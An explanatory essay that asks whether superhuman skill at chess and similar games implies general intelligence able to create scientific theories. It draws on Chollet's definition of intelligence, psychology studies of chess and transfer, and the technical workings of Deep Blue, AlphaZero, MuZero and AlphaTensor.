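# Does superhuman skill at tasks like chess imply a general intelligence that can create scientific theories?

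## What the question asks and what the terms mean

Computer programs have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs beat top players at Go and several video games. After each victory, some observers concluded that a machine that wins at something so hard for people must be close to thinking as people do. Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that many researchers in the 1970s thought chess required the entire scope of rational human thought.

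It is an open question whether a machine that beats everyone at one demanding task, such as chess, must also have the kind of intelligence that could invent a scientific theory or plan a new company. Its skill might only suggest that kind of intelligence, or have nothing to do with it.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that superhuman chess "implies" general intelligence may mean any of the following:

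- Implication: every system with superhuman skill at a narrow task has general intelligence.
- Evidence: superhuman skill at a narrow task makes it more likely that the system has general intelligence.
- Method: the techniques that produced the skill lead, with further development, to general intelligence.

A single counterexample refutes the implication claim, and Deep Blue is one because it could only play chess. The other two claims could still be true.

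Evidence comes in degrees. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is:

odds after = odds before × P(superhuman chess | general intelligence) / P(superhuman chess | no general intelligence)

Suppose an observer in 1970 gives odds of 1 to 99 that a certain future machine will have general intelligence, and thinks a machine would master chess with probability 0.9 if it had general intelligence and 0.1 if it didn't. Learning that the machine has mastered chess multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 percent. This is some evidence of general intelligence, but not enough to call the machine general. Now suppose engineers find a special-purpose method for winning at chess, so that a machine without general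 intelligence also masters the game with probability 0.9. The two probabilities are now equal, and mastering chess is no longer evidence of general intelligence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether a special-purpose method exists, which nobody can tell from how hard the task is for people.

The method claim is about the technique used to build a machine more than about any one machine. A chess program may be useless outside chess even if other engineers can apply its technique to new problems. Some people hold a strong version of the claim, that the technique needs only more data and computing power to produce general intelligence. A weaker version, that the technique is one of several parts needed, is much easier to defend.

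### Narrow systems, theories and plans

A narrow system is one built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including ones the system was not prepared for. This definition requires both breadth and the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, which other definitions often separate. Chollet contrasts Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, machines doing what would require intelligence in humans, with one that goes back to John McCarthy, machines doing tasks they have never seen and have not prepared for. Someone who counts only breadth can conclude that general intelligence is already here, as a commentary in *Nature* did in early 2026 for language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*,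 replied that this holds only "if we squint".

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning another. A chess player who quickly learns a chess variant shows transfer, and so would one who became better at algebra by playing chess.

A scientific theory is a set of claims that explains known observations and predicts new ones. Inventing theories is only part of scientific work, and a machine may be good at some parts and poor at others. The study of cholera in Victorian London illustrates four of these parts.

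One job is solving a problem that somebody has already posed, such as working out which houses are closer on foot to one street pump than to any other. Another is fitting a formula to data. The statistician William Farr found that the cholera death rate in London's districts fell steadily with their height above the Thames, and he wrote a formula that matched the figures well. He took the pattern as support for the common view that foul air near the river caused the disease. A third job is proposing a new explanation, as the physician John Snow did when he argued that people swallowed the cause of cholera in contaminated water. This accounted for Farr's pattern, since low-lying districts tended to drink dirtier water. It also predicted, as Farr's formula could not, that neighbours at the same height would die at different rates if different companies supplied their water. Snow checked in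 1854 and found that they did. A fourth job, which comes before the others, is choosing the question, such as how cholera gets from one person to the next rather than what sort of weather brings it on.

Farr's formula was accurate while his explanation was wrong, so a good fit to data is not yet a theory.

The four jobs also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether the work is good. An automatic checker is a program or rule that settles whether an answer is right without human judgement. The rules of chess include one, because they determine who has won. The pump problem has one too, and a computer can measure how closely a formula fits. Snow had no automatic checker for his explanation. He had to find out which company supplied which house, and many physicians remained unconvinced for years. It is hard to imagine a checker for the choice of a question. Where a checker exists, a machine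 can make millions of attempts and keep what works without human involvement.

A business plan is a causal account of how a venture will win customers and make money, with the steps to carry it out. Like a theory, it makes claims about causes nobody has yet observed at work (who will buy, why, and at what price) and predictions that sales will later confirm or refute. A plan can also fit the results without explaining them, since a company can prosper for reasons its plan never mentions. Unlike a theory, which is supposed to hold generally, a plan concerns one venture, and rivals who see that venture succeeding will change the market the plan describes.

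### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills, and holds that only the efficiency counts as intelligence. One of his examples is a program that plays a video game by lookup. Its makers record an enormous number of situations from the game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar recorded one and repeats its action. With enough recorded situations, such a program could master any game for which its makers can generate unlimited data. If the rules then change, the recordings are useless and the makers must start again, while a person who knew the old game might need an afternoon to adjust.

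A system can gain skill from unlimited data or from unlimited built-in knowledge, as when an engineer works out how to solve a puzzle and writes the solution down as a program. The intelligence in that case was the engineer's, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. His definition of intelligence therefore measures skill relative to the knowledge the system's makers built in and the amount of experience it needed. It also accounts for the range of tasks and how far they differ from anything the system or its developers had seen before.

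OpenAI Five, a real system from the same period, looks much like the lookup program. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire a broad range of skills. By his definition, superhuman skill at tasks like chess therefore does not imply general intelligence, but someone who defines intelligence by performance need not accept this. The lookup program is harder to dismiss because it gives a way to construct counterexamples for any definition that requires skill at more than one task.

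To measure intelligence as he had defined it, Chollet built a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles remained hard for AI systems for several years. By 2026, according to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models (language models with further training in working through problems step by step) had come close to the maximum score on the first version, and harder versions had been released. But a system can still reach a high score through a great deal of brute effort, and Chollet wanted people to look at efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

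His definition has critics. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes it as a definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that the coloured-grid puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Treating success at them as general intelligence would then repeat the old mistake about chess. This objection concerns the test and doesn't undermine the distinction between having a skill and acquiring it.

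### Why the inference looks natural in people

People have to learn chess, and Chollet points out that they learn such skills with a general ability they could have applied to many other tasks. A grandmaster's skill is therefore evidence of that ability. But a program may have become as strong in a way no human could, and then we can't make the same inference from its skill.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which seems to support the habit. Psychologists summarise this pattern in a single general factor, g. (Whether the test scores of AI systems correlate in the same way is a separate matter.) But the link between chess and reasoning is weaker than most people would guess. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found that chess skill correlated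 at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so fluid reasoning accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in chess skill. Someone whose chess skill is one standard deviation above the average in such a group would on average be about a quarter of a standard deviation above it in reasoning, which is less than four points on an IQ-style scale.

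The correlation was 0.32 in samples of young people and only 0.11 in adults. The adults were all ranked players and most of the young people were not, so the data cannot separate the effect of age from that of skill. For full-scale IQ the correlation was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that estimate rested on six results, and one group of elite young players pulled it down. Without them it was 0.24, the same as the overall average. Burgoyne and colleagues also warn that the ranked players in their samples differed less in strength than players in general do, which tends to shrink a correlation. The true figure for the whole population may well be higher. Sala and Gobet (2017) compared players with non-players in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* and found the players ahead by half a standard deviation in overall cognitive ability.

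That gap could arise because chess makes people cleverer or because clever people take up chess. Experiments with chess lessons can distinguish these explanations, and the results favour the second. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between skills that have little in common, such as chess and reading. *Beyond the 64 Squares*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies of chess teaching with 5,221 participants, found that children who took chess lessons gained on average 0.34 standard deviations more than children who did not, across academic and cognitive tests. But most of those studies compared the chess pupils with children who got nothing in place of the lessons, and a new activity can raise scores through excitement and expectation alone. In the only study that gave the other children a substitute activity, the gain was 0.10 standard deviations.

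One study is thin evidence, but music teaching offers a fuller comparison. The gain there fell from 0.25 to 0.03 when the control group also had an activity. Sala and Gobet explain the pattern by what experts learn. A strong chess player, for example, has memorised tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, which are of no use outside chess. In people, general ability helps to produce chess skill, but there is little sign that chess skill produces general ability. Great strength at chess is modest evidence of a powerful general mind, even in a human.

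### The first-step fallacy

The method claim could be true even if chess programs are very narrow, because a narrow program could still be an early stage of something general. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that AI researchers were too quick to assume this, and called the mistake the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term for the belief that the field has been moving along a single line towards real machine intelligence since its first programs, so that even a trivial improvement brings the goal closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but it can go no higher than the tree, and the climb teaches it nothing about what the rest of the journey would take.

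In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) applied this way of thinking to a colleague's list of the field's landmarks, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and judged them all dead ends based on what happened in the years that followed. His verdict on Samuel's program now looks premature, which suggests that dead ends are about as hard to recognise early as first steps. The program learned partly through self-play, or playing against a copy of itself, and some of the strongest game programs ever built used the same method decades later.

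The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument and applied it to modern systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She notes that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 each as a step towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the supposed continuum leaves out common sense, the background knowledge of the world that people use without noticing.

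In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the paper (Eevee🔹 2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo granted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it was capable of few-shot learning. Given a few examples of a task in its input, the model could often handle new cases without further training.

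This is a good reply, because picking up a task from a few examples is close to what Chollet's definition requires. It is not decisive, because GPT-3 had already processed an enormous amount of text, some of which may have contained very similar tasks, so needing only a few more examples doesn't mean it learned from little experience. Later results favour Ngo, since language models built on the same approach have solved nearly all of the first set of ARC puzzles. But these results don't support the case for Deep Blue, which had no comparable ability to pick up a new task.

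The charge of a first-step fallacy also proves less than the people who make it sometimes want. The Bullshit Machines, a website critical of the hype around language models, makes this charge against people who admit that the models "can't do math yet" but trust that they will improve. The models did improve, and have solved open problems in mathematics. The critics were right that past progress did not guarantee this, but to give a reason to expect failure, a critic has to name a particular obstacle and show that the method cannot get past it.

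Some evidence suggests that game-playing methods also work on a limited range of other problems. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 forum post, criticizes Mitchell for not mentioning that the techniques that succeeded at chess carried over fairly easily to other problems that a program can solve by searching a tree of possible moves. Its writer still agrees that people tend to see an advance as broader than it is.

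Participants in the Eevee🔹 thread also debated whether that reach extends to science. Mitchell had stressed that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while things a small child can do are often hard for them. Ngo replied that if chess and Go were easy after all, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon objected in 2022 that the games are finite, with a fixed board and a limited number of moves at every turn, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. His contrast is strongest for proposing explanations and choosing questions, where nobody can list the possible moves in advance. It is weaker for problems that someone has already stated precisely, and weakest where an automatic checker can test each attempt, because such problems have much in common with games.

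## Deep Blue: chess mastered by search

Chess appealed to the founders of artificial intelligence because its rules are exact and people find it hard to play well. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, called it an ideal starting point in his paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949. He noted that most people thought skilful play required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

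### What people expected of a chess machine

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built one of the first chess programs, leaned towards the first answer. They wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Simon had predicted in a banquet speech in November 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The speech was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

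The speech, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes at length, was mainly about management. Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if it could be stated explicitly in numbers and solved by a known and practical computation. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. For example, a sick-leave policy consists of words, and nobody can measure a public relations department's performance in numbers. Simon and Newell thought that programs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, were starting to solve such problems, and they listed chess, translation and engineering design among the activities under study. They expected the range of problems that machines could handle to grow until it matched the range of the human mind.

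The chess forecast took 40 years to come true, and the other three did not come true with it. The machine that beat the champion in 1997 could not prove theorems or write music. If all four forecasts had depended on a single ability, one would expect them to have come true together.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

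Mitchell's 2019 book on AI explains his reason for this, in a passage that a commenter quotes under the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, knew of experiments showing that expert players choose moves largely by recognising patterns. They see a configuration as a type of position that calls for a type of strategy. Hearst argued that a program without a general ability to perceive patterns and grasp abstract concepts would never play as well as the best humans. The experiments were good evidence about people, but his conclusion about machines also required that no other method would work. That was easy to believe in the mid-1970s, when the best programs played like good amateurs.

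### How the machine chose a move

Chess programs like Deep Blue choose a move by search, exploring possible moves and keeping those that score best. The possibilities form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply to another, and so on. The tree soon becomes too big to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and estimates who is winning.

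An evaluation function makes that estimate. A very simple one counts the pieces:

score = 9 × (queens ahead) + 5 × (rooks ahead) + 3 × (bishops and knights ahead) + 1 × (pawns ahead)

Serious programs add many smaller terms, such as one for how exposed each king is. A high score is good for the program and a low score is good for its opponent. The minimax procedure then works backwards from the estimates:

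1. Where it is the opponent's turn, give the position the lowest score among the positions that could follow, because the opponent will choose what is worst for the program.
2. Where it is the program's turn, give the position the highest score among those that could follow.
3. At the root, play the move with the highest score.

Suppose the program can play A or B. The opponent has two replies to A, leading to scores of 3 and 5, and will choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a score of 1. The program can now ignore every other reply to B, because the opponent can hold B to 1 or less and A guarantees 3. Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree, which saves work without lowering the quality of the chosen move. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes combining it with minimax as the best approach to chess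 programming.

Pruning can greatly reduce the number of lines a program has to examine. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead (three moves by each side) gives 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. Pruning works best if the program looks at the best move first in every position. To prove that it can get at least a certain score, it then has to examine only one move at each of its own turns, but all 35 replies at each of the opponent's. That makes 35³ lines, or 42,875. To prove that it can get no more, it has to examine all 35 of its own moves and one good reply to each, which adds another 42,875. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 85,749. A program can't know the best moves in advance, so it guesses an order, often from a shallower search, and saves somewhat less.

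Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could have gone through all 1.8 billion lines in about nine seconds. In three minutes, roughly the average time for a move in the match, it could examine 36 billion positions. That is enough for between six and seven half-moves without pruning, or about 13 with perfect pruning. (The real machine did not search every line to the same depth, and followed some sequences much further.)

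A chess machine's search depth grows slowly with its speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made an earlier type of chess machine a thousand times faster. Even with perfect pruning, searching two half-moves deeper takes about 35 times as much work, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds a little less than four half-moves.

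This was enough to produce moves that looked human. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Garry Kasparov describes a game from his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, in which the machine offered him a pawn. He saw no forced way for it to win the pawn back and thought the offer "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would recover the pawn, so the move was not a real sacrifice. Kasparov won that match. According to Communications of the ACM, he lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

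### What would have to change for another task

Much of Deep Blue was useful only for chess. It ran on 480 custom chips spread over 30 linked computers, and each chip had circuits for generating legal chess moves, detecting repeated positions and evaluating the board. IBM's designers wanted to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and they added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. They also gave the machine a library of openings. Engineers and chess players therefore supplied all of this knowledge, and the machine learned none of it itself.

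In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, the computer scientist Davis points out that Deep Blue had little knowledge even of chess. It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce an excellent next move. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the rematch, which removed that evidence. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and held that a reasoner capable of abstraction would still be vastly more creative and adaptable than one without it.

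To play Go, Deep Blue would have needed new rules, new chips and a new evaluation function. The rules are simple, but a Go position can offer up to 361 moves. With perfect pruning, a search of 36 billion positions looks 13 half-moves ahead in chess but only about eight in Go. The evaluation function would have been harder still, because a stone's value may depend on what happens dozens of moves later, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for that value.

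For a task such as explaining cholera, even the search procedure would have to be replaced. Minimax assumes an opponent who picks the most damaging reply, and a scientist has no such opponent. There is also no list of legal explanations to search. A list of every 20-word string from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would contain 10⁶⁰ candidates, and a computer running at Deep Blue's speed would need more than 10⁴⁴ years to go through them. It would also need a way to score each one.

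Search in a broader sense is still a plausible part of a general system wherever a program can check candidates automatically. Simon later described scientific discovery as a search guided by rules of thumb. But search only helps once something else supplies the candidates, scores them, and keeps their number manageable, which is the practical difficulty. The computer scientist John McCarthy, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, made the related point that chess programs rely on the limited effective branching of the tree of moves. Deep Blue therefore supports the weaker version of the method claim, that search is one of the parts a general system needs. It gives little reason to think that more search would supply the others.

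### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the field had wasted chess, which he saw as its best experimental tool. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly used to study heredity. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after the rematch, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. He said this would have produced some science, but mainly very fast flies. He had made the same complaint in an earlier draft (McCarthy, 1989), where he noted that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat.

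His review describes methods people use that chess programmers had abandoned or never managed to copy. Early programs, like people, examined only the moves that looked promising. Programmers gave this up around 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves, and computers had become fast enough to examine every move. McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did some of this selection deep in the search tree. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, whereas later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.

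People also divide a position into regions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as on the ordinary board, while the programs of the day would be unable to search deeply. His example is a test of transfer, similar to Chollet's question about what happens to a program when the rules change.

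Barbara Liskov had done research of the kind McCarthy wanted. She studied what chess books teach about winning certain endgames and found that it is something like a way of comparing two positions to see whether one is an improvement, rather than a complete procedure. McCarthy considered such comparisons an important feature of human intelligence. But the incentives favoured programs that won. He recalled telling an official at a US defence research agency in the 1970s that a student's program for finding checkmates had contributed to the recognition of complex patterns. The official accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

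McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines. He was right that champion-level play needed far less computing than Deep Blue used. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. But it was still only a chess program, and while limiting computation favours efficient play, that efficiency may depend on knowledge as specialised as Deep Blue's.

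### Why the expectation failed

Hearst correctly described how people play chess, but he was wrong that a machine had to play the same way. Chess has few enough moves, and a rough score of a position is accurate enough, that a fast computer can calculate instead of recognizing patterns. In Simon and Newell's terms, Deep Blue's builders had turned chess into a well-structured problem, but this did not help with ill-structured problems such as the executive's sick-leave policy.

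Hofstadter had accepted this before the 1997 match. After Deep Blue won the opening game in 1996, The Spokesman-Review reported him saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Time's *How Hard Is Chess* makes the same argument by pointing out that people need minds to do arithmetic, yet nobody thinks mechanical calculators have them.

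This is the second of Shannon's two options. The revision was justified in this case, though it can look like changing the test after a machine has passed it. Deep Blue's builders had shown exactly how a machine without general intelligence could win, so winning was now little evidence of general intelligence. The same revision would be unfair to a system whose method nobody had shown to be special-purpose.

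Hofstadter's later remarks illustrate two lessons that people draw from Deep Blue. In a 2013 magazine profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he dismissed its chess with "so what?" because it revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a board. A year later he told a group of Google engineers that his 1979 guess had been "dead wrong". By 2023, in an interview with Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, he was listing Kasparov's defeat among the supposedly unreachable goals that machines had begun to reach, followed by Go, translation and poetry. He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. Deep Blue is fair evidence that experts can badly misjudge which tasks machines will be able to do, but inferring that it was an early form of the systems that came later would be the first-step fallacy.

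The roboticist Hans Moravec had explained in 1988 why such misjudgements are common. Like Mitchell after him, he noted that adult skills such as checkers are fairly easy to program, while a one-year-old's ability to see and move around is very hard to program. He reasoned that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

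It is unclear which side of this divide scientific theories fall on. Inventing theories is recent and hard for people, so Moravec's reasoning supports Ngo's suggestion that physics might be easy for machines too. But John Snow's explanation of cholera also depended on everyday knowledge of how people fetch and drink water, which people acquire without effort and Deep Blue never needed.

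## AlphaZero: one learning method for several games

Deep Blue's knowledge of chess came from engineers and chess players. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and learned to play each game well by playing against itself. AlphaZero is therefore a much better case than Deep Blue for the claim that the methods behind superhuman play lead towards general intelligence.

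### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs are useful. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs an estimate of how the game will end, along with a probability for every move, which serves as a first guess at which moves to search.

The program then improves on the guess with Monte Carlo tree search, which in training runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the result from there, and the program includes that estimate in a running average for every move along the line. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that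 averaging suits a neural network better than Deep Blue's minimax procedure, because the network's errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax carries the biggest error up to the root of the game tree.

At every position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula for AlphaZero's successor, which used the same constants in board games:

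score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average estimated result after move a, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- P(a) is the probability the network gave to move a.
- N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried move a.
- N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position.
- C is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which grows very slowly. It is about 1.26 after 100 simulations and 1.29 after 800.

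The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations from it:

| Move | P(a) | N(a) | Q(a) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Move A has the best average so far, but the next simulation tries move B because 19 attempts are too few to rule B out. Move C has the largest bonus, but its results are so poor that the search skips it for now.

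If the search stopped here, it would have spent 79 percent of its simulations on A, 19 percent on B and 2 percent on C. The network's first guess was 60, 30 and 10. The search has looked ahead and the network has not, so the search's percentages are usually the better guide, and AlphaZero trains the network to output them next time. It also trains the network to predict who won. For each position, training reduces this quantity:

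loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and v is the result the network predicted. π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The last term discourages very large parameters θ. A better network makes the next search better, which produces better training data. The first games are random, and nobody has to judge them, because the rules determine who won.

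### The results, with and without the rules

DeepMind published the full results in *Science* in December 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi it won 91.2 percent of its games against the champion program Elmo. In Go it won 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned from self-play. (That opponent had received less than a quarter of the training that AlphaGo Zero eventually got.)

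The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody can say exactly how equal the contest was. But AlphaZero won at chess despite examining far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time.

Deep Blue succeeded without the general ability to perceive patterns that Eliot Hearst thought a champion program would need. AlphaZero does depend on recognising patterns, and Silver and colleagues describe its selective search as arguably more humanlike, but it can recognise patterns only in the game it trained on. Hearst was therefore wrong that a champion program must play as people do, and also that superhuman pattern recognition requires a general ability.

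AlphaZero still used the rules during its search to determine which moves were legal, where they led and whether the game was over. Its successor MuZero, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learned a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, and another uses that list and a possible move to produce a new list. The network is trained only to make these lists yield accurate predictions of moves, results and points scored. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 Atari video games it played.

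Schrittwieser and colleagues say that such a program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero seems close to a scientist in that it built a predictive model from experience, but other software enforced the rules of its games, listed the legal moves at each turn and announced the result. The lists of numbers also don't have to correspond to anything on the board, so nobody can read the rule for castling out of them. Longer searches kept improving MuZero's play in Go, but in the video games the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, presumably because the model was less accurate there.

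### A general method and a narrow agent

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well, so there was no transfer in the strict sense. Part of the reason is that each of the chess network's 4,672 outputs represents moving a piece from a certain square in a certain way, and none represents placing a stone on a Go board. The chess network would also have to be rebuilt to play on John McCarthy's imaginary board of 8 squares by 32.

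AlphaZero also needed an enormous amount of experience to acquire its skill. It played 44 million games of chess in training, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. By Chollet's definition, which measures skill against the experience needed to gain it, AlphaZero's intelligence is low even at chess.

IBM would have had to rebuild most of Deep Blue for it to play Go. DeepMind could move AlphaZero from one game to another while keeping the same algorithm and network design. It had to supply the new rules, a way of encoding the board and moves, and a few adjusted settings, then train the system again for between nine hours and 13 days. This supports the method claim, although AlphaZero is about as narrow a system as Deep Blue.

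DeepMind was fairly open about this. Its 2018 announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, acknowledged that systems with great skill at one task often fail when the task changes slightly. It called AlphaZero an important step towards overcoming the problem and hoped that general-purpose learning systems would one day help with important scientific questions. How far that hope is reasonable depends on what the method needs from a problem:

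- A simulator, or enough experience to learn one. The search has to know, at least approximately, what each action would lead to.
- A clear score. A program must be able to tell a good outcome from a bad one without asking anybody.
- Very many trials. Early attempts are close to random, and nearly all of them are bad.

John Snow had none of these conditions when he tried to explain cholera. He couldn't change London's water supply a million times to see what happened. Much of science is like this, especially where experiments are slow or the question is unclear. But the conditions hold in parts of mathematics and computer science, where a computer can carry out every step and check the result. DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied a similar method to formal mathematical proofs.

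### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

In 2022 DeepMind used the method to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices usually takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven but uses more additions. The saving is greater for large matrices, because Strassen's method can be applied repeatedly by treating them as 2-by-2 tables of smaller matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications to (7/8)¹⁰ of the original, or about a quarter.

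Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such tricks into a game for one player, and their program AlphaTensor played it. The game works as follows for the 2-by-2 case:

1. The board is a 4 × 4 × 4 block of numbers. Each number stands for an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second, and an entry of the answer. It is 1 if the product of the first two belongs in that entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 numbers are 1.
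2. A move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the places in the answer where their product should go. The computer subtracts the effect of this from the block.
3. The game ends when every number in the block is 0. The list of moves is then a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it needs.

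The obvious strategy removes a single 1 with each move and takes eight moves. One of Strassen's multiplications is (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂), which contributes to the top-left and bottom-right entries of the answer. As a move in the game, it removes two of the 1s but turns six of the 0s into −1s, which later moves have to change back to 0s. A player who looked only one move ahead would reject it. The move resembles a sacrifice in chess, and AlphaZero's search is good at finding such moves.

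Larger matrices are far harder, with more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn in most of the interesting cases. AlphaTensor started without any known algorithms, rediscovered Strassen's and then found faster ones for some sizes. For 4-by-4 matrices, using Strassen's trick twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Communications of the ACM described the results as more theoretical than practical at the time.

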